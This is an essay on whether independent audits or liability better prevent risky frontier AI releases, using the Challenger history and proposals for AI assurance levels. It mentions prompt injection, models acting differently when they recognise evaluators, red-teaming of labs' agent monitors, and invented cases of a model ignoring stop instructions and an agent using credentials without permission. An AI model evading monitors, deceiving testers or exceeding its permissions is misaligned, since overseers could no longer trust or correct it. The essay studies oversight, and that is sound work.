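# Independent outside review versus liability and deterrence as remedies for risky AI releases

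## Two explanations for a dangerous release

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. If it releases the model despite warnings from staff or test results, and the warnings prove right, legislators and courts have to decide what to do about that developer and others like it. Most proposals rely on one of two remedies. Under outside review, outsiders examine the company's systems, evidence and decisions. Under liability and deterrence, the law makes the company pay for harm or fines it for breaking rules, so that a dangerous release costs more than it earns.

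Which remedy works better depends largely on why the company went ahead with the release. If its leaders knew the danger but expected to profit anyway, they could mislead an outside reviewer, whereas a large enough fine would change their calculation. If the staff had instead seen the same warning so often that they stopped treating it as one, they would expect no harm and therefore no fine. An outsider asking naive questions might then do more good. Social scientists developed both explanations long before large language models existed, mainly by studying business firms, government agencies and the space shuttle.

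### The amoral calculator

In 1984 the regulation scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz used the term "amoral calculator" for a firm that breaks the law because it expects to gain by doing so. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) summarises the model as saying that managers under competitive pressure will violate the law to reach the firm's goals unless the penalties they anticipate, discounted by the chance of delaying or avoiding them, exceed the benefit. In symbols, a firm that stands to gain G and faces a penalty F with probability p goes ahead when G > pF. The term also fits an organisation that accepts a known danger no rule forbids, if it weighs the gain against the expected penalty in the same way. Vaughan notes that people also apply the model where the goal isn't profit, as with universities that break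 recruiting rules to win games and police departments that break the law to make arrests.

Kagan and Scholz recommended deterrence for firms that weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty, negotiation for firms that break a rule on principle because their managers consider it unreasonable, and education for firms that break it through incompetence. They warned that enforcement designed for one of these causes backfires when the violation had another.

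Another possibility is normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated warning signs as normal and acceptable. Its members may be competent, accept the rules, and believe they are following them.

### How the shuttle boosters became an acceptable risk

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F, although engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025).

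The presidential commission that investigated the accident described schedule pressure, broken rules and suppressed information. That looks like amoral calculation. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she first saw it that way and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of work, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had complied with them. "My hypothesis went into the trash can, and I started over," she writes. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

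The reconstruction showed a repeating cycle. The engineers had predicted no damage to the boosters, so any damage on a returning shuttle was an anomaly. The work group (the NASA and contractor staff responsible for the boosters) at first treated it as an escalated risk. The group ran tests and calculations, identified a cause, fixed it, and concluded that the joint was still within tolerable limits. It then classed the joint as an "Acceptable Risk", the official label every component needed before a launch, and recommended that the shuttle fly. When the next anomaly appeared, the group already had an argument for tolerating the previous one. It judged the new damage against the damage it had already accepted, and so widened the limits of what it would tolerate.

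The pattern of evidence made this easy. Most flights came back with no booster anomaly. The anomalies that did occur seemed random, and engineers could trace each one to a local cause. Vaughan thinks the signal would have been strong enough to challenge the group's belief if damage had appeared on every flight from a common cause, or if it had all come at once.

Those beliefs are the most immediate of the three causes in her account. To explain why the group held on to them through years of contrary evidence, she turns to what she calls the culture of production, the assumptions about normal work that the group absorbed from the engineering profession and from NASA. The Apollo moon programme had left NASA devoted to quantitative rigour. In the 1970s the agency persuaded Congress to fund the shuttle by promising a vehicle that would fly often and largely pay for itself, which made cost and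 schedule a constant concern. Heavy use of contractors, and tighter regulation of government agencies in the 1980s, then added a mass of procedure. The booster group tried to satisfy all these demands together. It had numbers to back its assessments, and concern about cost and schedule discouraged it from halting flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage. Because the group had followed every procedure, its members trusted the result.

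The remaining cause is structural secrecy, the way division of labour, hierarchy and information overload keep people from knowing what others in the organisation know, without anyone intending to hide it. To guard against this, NASA had internal and external safety panels and held a Flight Readiness Review before each launch, in which people from outside the work group challenged the group's analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts. Reviewers could not study the engineering behind each one, so they relied on briefings from the work groups and could question only what those groups presented. They could catch an error in a calculation, but they were badly placed to notice that the damage NASA tolerated had grown from one flight to the next. Anyone who recommends review as the cure for normalization has to explain why the extensive review NASA already had did not prevent it.

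All three causes played a part on the night before the launch, when 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. The Thiokol engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument and challenged the engineers unusually harshly. Thiokol then muted its line for a private discussion, during which its administrators reversed the recommendation. The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites did not know this. The engineers were also unaware that those people expected a cancellation. The work group had the data to chart temperature against booster damage across all previous launches but had not done so. After the accident, two commission investigators, neither of them an engineer,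 made that comparison and found a clear correlation.

### Fitting the control to the cause

Vaughan concludes from this history that strategies of control should target the causes of the problem. If an organisation punishes or dismisses the person who made a bad decision but leaves the schedule, reporting lines and shared assumptions unchanged, that person's successor will face the same pressures and may well make the same decision.

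Vaughan makes a stronger claim about deterrence. She argues that sanctions "cannot figure into individual calculations" when the people involved have come to see conduct that outsiders would call deviant as legitimate. In the inequality above, the p that matters is the decision-maker's own estimate. Someone who believes that he is following the rules and that the product will work puts p close to zero, so doubling F changes almost nothing. Fines can also add to the competitive pressure that helped cause the trouble. Vaughan would keep punishment for public accountability and restitution, but add measures aimed at the organisation itself, including frequent visits by outside regulators.

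The argument is sound for people who have no doubts left, but her own account suggests that the booster group still had some. She describes "growing doubt, uncertainty, and anxiety" among its members, and says that concern about cost and schedule kept them from stopping flights for further tests. If they were worried about delay, they were already making some kind of trade-off, and a heavier penalty for an accident could in principle have led them to run those tests. The argument is also of little help in understanding the executives who set the schedule, who may never have looked at a damaged O-ring and may have been thinking about money all along.

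### How often organisations calculate

If controls should fit causes, legislators need to know roughly how common each cause is, but the evidence is poor. Vaughan's review of the research found that scholars had often assumed calculation but seldom tested for it, partly because outsiders rarely get to watch such decisions. An early and influential study was Gilbert Geis's 1967 account of price fixing among heavy electrical equipment makers, whose executives admitted knowing that the scheme was illegal. Even this case is ambiguous, because the executives were also following industry custom and Vaughan thinks they did not regard their conduct as deviant.

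The most useful count comes from *Wayward Governance* (Grabosky 1989), a set of 17 case studies of illegality in Australian public bodies. Peter Grabosky, a criminologist, compared each case with existing theories of why organisations break the law. The amoral calculator explanation clearly fitted one case, the decision to bulldoze an Aboriginal sacred site in the Northern Territory, and "perhaps" a second, the start of an illegal telephone-tapping programme by New South Wales police. He found no careful weighing of risks and benefits in the others. Vaughan cites the figure as 2 of 17, omitting the "perhaps".

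The absence of calculation in fifteen cases does not show that normalization explains them, however. Grabosky found that many involved lapses of supervision by middle managers, which Kagan and Scholz would call incompetence. Communication breakdowns and organisational complexity mattered less than he had expected, which gives little support to structural secrecy as a general explanation. He did find practices that had become routine, such as the beating of prisoners at Grafton Gaol and the fabrication of confessions by police. The telephone tapping fits both calculation and normalization. It may have begun as a calculated step, and it became a common part of criminal investigations over nearly twenty years. The officers involved knew that it was illegal and refused to co-operate with the authorities until they had immunity from prosecution.

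Grabosky warns against generalising too far from his cases, which he did not choose at random and which lean towards publicised scandals. More important for AI, the cases concern public bodies, most of which had no product to sell and no investors to satisfy, so they probably understate how often commercial firms calculate.

Figures for private firms are no more reliable. Regulators often repeat a rule of thumb that they credit to Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War: 20 percent of those under a rule will obey it automatically, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will comply as long as someone catches the 5 percent. *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, an essay in a Cato Institute policy magazine, traces the numbers to his memoir. Bowles had put the dishonest share at 2 or 3 percent, had done no systematic research, and was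 writing about individual motorists under a wartime ban on pleasure driving. The same essay cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that perhaps as many as 75 percent of major polluters violate their requirements each year. The estimate measures how often firms break rules, but not why. The essay also mentions companies, including early Uber, that observers describe as having built their strategy around pushing or breaking legal limits, which would make their violations deliberate.

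Cary Coglianese notes in *Building Better Compliance* (2022) that nobody routinely collects data on corporate compliance across the board, so enforcement still relies on "aphorisms and hunches". We therefore have no defensible estimate of how often firms that ignore a warning have first calculated the likely gains and losses, and a law that presumes either explanation would be based on a guess.

### Two disputed cases

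Scholars often cite the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s with a dangerous design flaw, as proof of amoral calculation. Vaughan describes an internal memo in which Ford officials calculated the cost of redesigning and retooling, estimated the probability of accidents and deaths, and valued a human life at $200,000. The redesign would have cost far more than the accidents, and production went ahead. Yet Frank Cullen, whose research on the case Vaughan treats as authoritative, told her that the officials may have been conforming to the norms of their company and a competitive industry, and may have seen the decision as "simply good business".

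Both readings can be true, and the disagreement matters less for the choice of remedy than it seems. Deterrence requires people to count costs, but not to feel guilty about what they are counting. If courts had made each death expensive enough, the calculation Vaughan describes would have favoured the redesign, even if the officials at Ford thought the exercise was normal. A penalty could have changed a number in Ford's calculation, but the booster group at NASA had classed the danger as acceptable and had no such number.

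The explanation of the Challenger accident is also disputed. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book on the accident, the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) argues that NASA knowingly chose the risk and that "mistake" is the wrong word. He points out that NASA picked Thiokol's joint although it ranked last of four designs on engineering, that top officials later cut safety staff and testing, and that nobody told the crew about the O-ring problems. On the final night, the engineers unanimously opposed launching, and four managers overruled them. The engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Allinson also cites the argument of the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, that partial erosion of the O-rings was a sign of failure rather than evidence of a remaining safety margin,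 because the designers had not meant them to erode.

Allinson establishes that managers knew of a defect, but not that they saw a serious chance of disaster and judged the launch worth it, as an amoral calculator would have. According to Vaughan, every contractor engineer but one left the teleconference expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. Allinson reports that NASA management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while Feynman, using past performance, put it at 1 in 100. A group that had normalised the danger would produce a figure like NASA's, but so would managers who needed a convenient one. Allinson also reports that senior managers testified they would have stopped the launch had they known of the engineers' resistance. They may have had reasons to say this after the disaster, but if they were telling the truth, it supports Vaughan's explanation that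 structural secrecy kept the decisive information from the people with the power to act on it.

Allinson's argument is stronger for people higher up the organisation. Vaughan accepts that senior officials and politicians made the bargains that put the shuttle under pressure, but she clears them of amoral calculation because they intended no harm. That test is too strict, because an amoral calculator can accept the chance of an accident in return for a gain without wanting the accident. Vaughan's evidence on the booster group cannot settle whether the officials who cut testing thought about that chance. Normalization is the most plausible explanation for the people who assessed the boosters, but the question remains open for the people who set their budget and schedule. Allinson is also right that following the rules does not make a decision blameless. Vaughan agrees that people must answer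 for the harm they cause, and a finding of normalization does not remove that responsibility.

### Signs that separate the explanations

Writers on AI have begun to borrow Vaughan's term. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Simon Willison (2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on how companies build products around language models. Willison is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and a model follows them when it reads the text. Rehberger argues that vendors confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He says they let systems take consequential actions based on untrusted output, see that usually nothing goes wrong, and gradually become less careful or drop human oversight.

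The pattern closely resembles the booster cycle, with each uneventful deployment corresponding to a shuttle that returned safely. But the only evidence of vendors' beliefs in the passages Willison quotes is their behavior. A company that fully understood the weakness and shipped because customers were paying would look much the same from outside. An investigator needs internal records and testimony to tell the two explanations apart.

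Even those can mislead. Grabosky observes that executives may arrange to stay ignorant, or may avoid creating records that would show they knew. Ministers claimed ignorance in three of his cases, and in two of them their own subordinates cast doubt on the claim. Arranged ignorance is a form of concealment, although in the records it resembles structural secrecy. The electrical executives show that knowledge of a violation is not conclusive either. The signs below are therefore stronger evidence together than singly. They come from the cases above, and the contrast between sudden and gradual change is based almost entirely on the booster history.

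| What to examine | Suggests an amoral calculator | Suggests normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the anomaly | Staff left it out, softened it or kept the discussion oral | Staff logged it openly, with an analysis that ends in "acceptable" |
| The rule | Staff knew that they were breaking it | Staff can name the procedure they believed they were following |
| Information for reviewers | Someone held back particular findings | Reviewers received the findings but missed the pattern in a mass of other material |
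| Reasons written down at the time | Documents set the cost of harm or penalties against the cost of a fix | Documents argue that harm is unlikely and cite earlier cases that ended well |
| Timing | Standards fell suddenly, when money or a deadline was at stake | Standards slipped in small steps, each resting on the one before |
| Conduct after the harm | Staff deny knowledge or hold out for immunity | Staff are surprised and admit that their analysis was wrong |

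## How independent outside review works

An investigator can look for those signs after a release has gone wrong. Outside review is meant to catch the trouble earlier, while somebody can still change the decision. It suits normalization of deviance because an outside reviewer can raise doubts even when the developer's staff have none.

### From evidence to decision

In a complete review, someone who does not share the team's beliefs gets access to the raw evidence, compares it with a standard fixed in advance, and reports to someone outside the team. The reviewer, or whoever receives the report, can then delay or stop the release. A review that is missing even one of these steps may have no effect on the release, even if it looks thorough.

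Suppose a developer's testers find that a model ignores an instruction to stop in 1 percent of trials. The figure rises to 2 percent in the next version and 4 percent in the one after that, and each time the testers write that the rise is small and the model is fit to release. A colleague who helped write the earlier reports will probably agree, whereas a newcomer has no earlier conclusion to defend. But a newcomer who receives only the latest summary can do little more than check its arithmetic. With the test records for all three versions, the newcomer would see that the rate has quadrupled.

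Whether 4 percent is too high depends on the standard. If the developer set a ceiling of 1 percent before the first test, the reviewer can report a clear breach. If it sets the ceiling after seeing each result, it will keep raising the limit as failures increase, as happened with the shuttle boosters. The finding then has to reach someone other than the head of the testing team, who has already accepted one rise and may well accept another. A board or regulator has less to defend, but its view matters only if the company has to wait for it before releasing the model. Otherwise the model may be in public use before anyone reads the report.

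### Vaughan's case for outsiders

Vaughan writes that outsiders miss much, but "they may see what insiders take for granted and thus cannot see". They can also issue warnings and impose sanctions, which she describes as signals that contradict what the group has come to believe. Most of the signals that the booster group at NASA received were safe shuttle returns, which reinforced its beliefs.

She therefore recommends wider use of a compliance strategy, in which regulators inspect often and negotiate with managers over how to meet the rules. They seldom impose sanctions, but the possibility gives them leverage. Regulators already favour this strategy for hazardous materials and risky technologies, where punishment after the harm would come too late. Frequent inspection also reduces structural secrecy, since an inspector on site can question the people who did the work instead of relying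 on a summary.

Vaughan also draws on the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who argued in 1975 that the law should pay more attention to how companies decide than to what they decide. Stone proposed public directors on company boards, government inspectors inside firms, and court settlements requiring a company to fix how information flows within it.

The evidence for these measures is weaker than the reasoning behind them. The best example in the Challenger history is the chart of temperature against booster damage that two outsiders made after the accident. But they already knew which part had failed and had good reason to suspect the cold. A reviewer before the launch would have had to pick the boosters out of millions of parts. Vaughan also concedes that frequent visits may lead some employees to hide their conduct more carefully, so the strategy works best where people believe they have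 nothing to hide.

### Why NASA's reviewers missed the boosters

NASA's Flight Readiness Review already had some of the features Vaughan recommends, and she thinks it worked well as a review system. But its reviewers depended on the work groups for their evidence. The review had four tiers, each building on the conclusions of the one below. The booster group defended its position with numbers year after year, until senior administrators and safety officials also accepted the risk. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" the pattern of flying with damage instead of reversing it. After the accident, a House of Representatives committee similarly concluded that nobody could expect these reviews to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project's managers had already judged acceptable.

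NASA also had an internal safety organisation, which depended on the agency for its money and authority. To save money, NASA cut the safety staff while the number of flights was rising, and shifted more of the oversight to contractors. The remaining staff could not run their own tests, so they had no results to set against the work group's. They heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious, and normalization had distorted that judgement.

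NASA's safety staff had little standing. After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an external body, was more independent. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test in 1967, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. But the panel could only advise, and it inspected infrequently. Because the damage came and went, its inspectors would probably have seen an isolated incident or nothing.

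The presidential commission told NASA to set up a headquarters safety office with its own funding and direct authority over every safety body in the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and drew their funds from the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, and a run of successful missions made the cuts look reasonable. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the external fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it. Investigators then recommended a technical authority with direct funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to Vaughan, NASA had rushed to design a new safety centre before the investigators published their report, and later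 found that it was not what they had in mind.

We can infer from these failures what independence requires. Reviewers need evidence that the team has not selected for them, and the means to run their own tests. Their budgets and careers should not depend on anyone responsible for the schedule. They need to attend the meeting where the decision is made, with enough authority that it cannot go ahead without them. They also need to follow a problem across many releases, because each step towards accepting it may look sensible on its own. Formal separation is not enough, since the advisory panel had that and still missed the trend. Independence can also erode through the same process it is meant to prevent, because each safe flight makes the reviewers seem less necessary.

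### What an audit of an AI company covers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for applying outside review to AI. They define an audit as a review by outside experts who have deep access to a frontier developer's non-public information. The experts check the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended AI behaviour; theft of models or data, or tampering with them; and harms from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence.

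Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest, a problem they call an abstraction error. An auditor may clear the public version of a model while employees are using a more capable one with wider permissions. The company may later loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool, so that the audit no longer covers the system in use. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help fulfil it when other software breaks the job into smaller tasks. The company may also secure its public product but leave its stored models poorly protected. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the company's safeguards.

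Auditors therefore study the computing hardware and the company's governance as well as its models. A gap in the records of computer use may point to a training run that nobody disclosed, or to a company that has lost track of its own work. Studying governance means finding out who makes each decision, what evidence they use, and what incentives the people who write the safety documents have. This helps auditors judge how far to trust everything else. The shuttle history supports studying governance, since an inspector could not have discovered NASA's shifting limits by examining a single booster.

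### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can establish more when they have more time and access. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Readers can see from an audit's level how confident the auditor can be and what the auditor has taken on trust.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an ordinary software interface; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
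| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; breaches of policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
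| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

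The lower levels would not have helped much at NASA. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, much as the readiness reviewers relied on briefings. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and asks staff whether they follow its policies in practice. Those checks would expose a careless developer, but they could miss one that had come to treat a danger as normal. The booster group followed NASA's procedures, so an auditor who compared practice with policy would have passed it. The auditor would have needed to compare the booster's performance with an outside standard, or with the original prediction that the O-rings would not erode at all, to catch the problem. AAL-3 would help more, because auditors at that level spend years with a company and review its exceptions to safety rules as it makes them. However, the levels differ largely in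 how well they rule out deception, so even a higher level could miss a mistaken belief that staff sincerely share.

Reviewers cannot stop a release at any level of review. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to executives, the board and in some cases a regulator, and those recipients would decide whether to act.

### Where outside testing stands

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user. Companies took part voluntarily. Evaluators usually assessed a model's capabilities once, and paid less attention to how the company managed risk. A review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, was among the first audits to reach AAL-1. It examined a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

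Access has improved since then. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would take part in a pilot.

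Outside reviews vary in depth. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within it.

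Apollo's project meets the AAL-2 standard for duration and comes close on technical access, since the team will see unreleased models and training data. But its scope is much narrower than that of an AAL-2 audit, which also covers the company's wider practices and its records of decisions. Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1. The most ambitious outside work at OpenAI thus falls between the two levels. This is a clear advance on 2025, but many safety researchers complain that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have not received the "employee-level access" Altman pledged.

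Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These protections are useful, but they still give OpenAI a say over what may be the most valuable evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. NASA's reviewers had much the same problem, because they received far more paper than they could absorb.

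OpenAI has also tried to shape the standard. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and asked for time to fix problems before publication. A delay for repairs is reasonable, because an attacker could exploit a flaw as soon as it became public. The choice of subjects is more troubling, because even a well-meaning company may leave out a danger that its staff have stopped worrying about. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen an inquiry as it goes on, but acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for a full audit.

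### What outsiders have found

Even limited access has produced results. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access, and he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that a similar three-week exercise had found a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

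Research by Transluce suggests another reason to use outsiders. Krywko reports that in August 2026, Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Staff who test a model under their own names may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Outside testers will have the same problem if a model can recognise them.

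These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find flaws a company's own staff have missed. They are weaker evidence that outside review corrects normalization, in which staff get used to warnings, because the flaws in these cases had gone unnoticed. A skilled attacker on the company's payroll might have found the same flaws if given three weeks to work on nothing else.

### Too few auditors and ageing methods

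There might not be enough auditors if every frontier developer needed an audit. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Brundage and colleagues accept that the pool of experts is small and that many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. Miles Brundage was an adviser at OpenAI before he founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how hard it is to stay both close to the industry and independent of it.

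Brundage and colleagues propose dividing the work of an audit. A lead auditor with no direct stake in the company would take responsibility for the result and hire specialists for particular parts of the audit. Recent employees of the company could contribute within a narrow remit, and existing security firms could test its defences. This should work well for security, where many such firms already exist. It will be harder to find outsiders who understand how the newest models are trained, since few people learn that outside frontier developers. Some contributors to the proposal also work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business if audits became routine.

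Putting auditors inside companies makes better use of the few available, but they may become less detached. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo pictures auditors with a badge and a desk who go to Friday drinks and find that the staff have almost become their friends. This is a serious objection to Vaughan's on-site regulators too, because she values them for not having absorbed the culture. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but such rules do little to stop auditors and staff from becoming friends. Replacing the auditors regularly would bring in fresh perspectives, but the auditors would lack the long-term view that NASA's reviewers needed. An AAL-3 audit might provide some of both, with a lead auditor who stays for years and specialists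 who come and go.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of each review on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change at any time. They would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Auditors also need to check repairs. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

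More frequent tests will not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises the tester. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who leads Transluce. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told Krywko. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Steinhardt replies that random samples of use do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Sampling could still reveal a gradual change in behaviour of the kind NASA failed to chart, but only once people were already using the model.

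## Tracking anomalies and getting warnings out of the organisation

Before it launched Challenger, NASA had the data it needed to link booster damage to the cold. On the eve of the launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights on which heat or hot gas had affected the O-rings. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Because the managers left out the flights without such damage, they could not tell whether damage was more common in cold weather.

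After the accident, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident charted flights without O-ring damage as well as those with it. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone looking back can choose the dividing temperature to fit the results. The commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F, and Challenger launched at 36°F.

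The booster group had not looked for this pattern because it had a separate explanation for each incident. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, cites damage caused by a piece of lint on an O-ring. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three nights of about 20°F and suffered the worst damage so far. Engineers suspected the cold but thought such a cold spell was unlikely to happen again, so the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

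From the middle of 1985, O-rings eroded on every flight. That should have been hard to explain away, but the group had introduced a new procedure that it expected to increase erosion, so it took the damage as a sign that it understood the joint. A long record of anomalies is of little use if the people reviewing it can change which results count as warnings.

### What an anomaly register needs

An anomaly register is a running record of departures from the designers' predictions, which lets someone compare each new event with all the earlier ones. NASA had a problem-tracking system, and its failures suggest how to design a better one.

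Staff need a written definition of what they must report, and it should be based on the original prediction. NASA kept tracking only anomalies "outside the data base" of previous flights. Once a flight had come back with a certain kind of damage, similar damage on a later flight no longer stood out, and the commission found that major problems dropped out of the system this way. The original prediction was that the rings would not erode, so staff using a definition based on it would have recorded every eroded ring.

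They also need a threshold for action, written before the data arrive. In March 1984 the booster project calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. It accepted this because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. After further tests, the project decided that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The project's latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070 inches, but nobody mentioned the discrepancy at the next top-level readiness review. New tests can be a good reason to change a limit, but the register should still record the old limit, who changed it and why.

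Counts of anomalies mean little without a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights. For an AI system, the measure might be the number of tasks, conversations or hours of operation. A tester who finds ten failures in 1,000 tasks has more cause for concern than one who finds ten in a million.

Someone outside the project should be responsible for the register. After the nozzle ring failed, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the project had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for each later flight, six in a row before Challenger. Senior officials apparently did not know the constraint existed. The commission said NASA's rules required the project to tell them, although Vaughan maintains that the managers broke no rules.

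Finally, project staff should need outside approval to close an anomaly or reclassify it as acceptable. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had written the letter making the request, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request but that the staff who ran the tracking system mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. As a result, he said, it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review.

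### A threshold that moves

An example with invented figures shows how a register would reveal a drifting standard. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers count how often the agent uses a file or password without permission. Before they test the first version, the developer sets a limit of 2 such events per 10,000 tasks.

| Version | Tasks run | Events | Rate per 10,000 tasks | Limit in the release report | Reason given for the limit |
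|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Set before testing |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | A faulty test tool caused some events |
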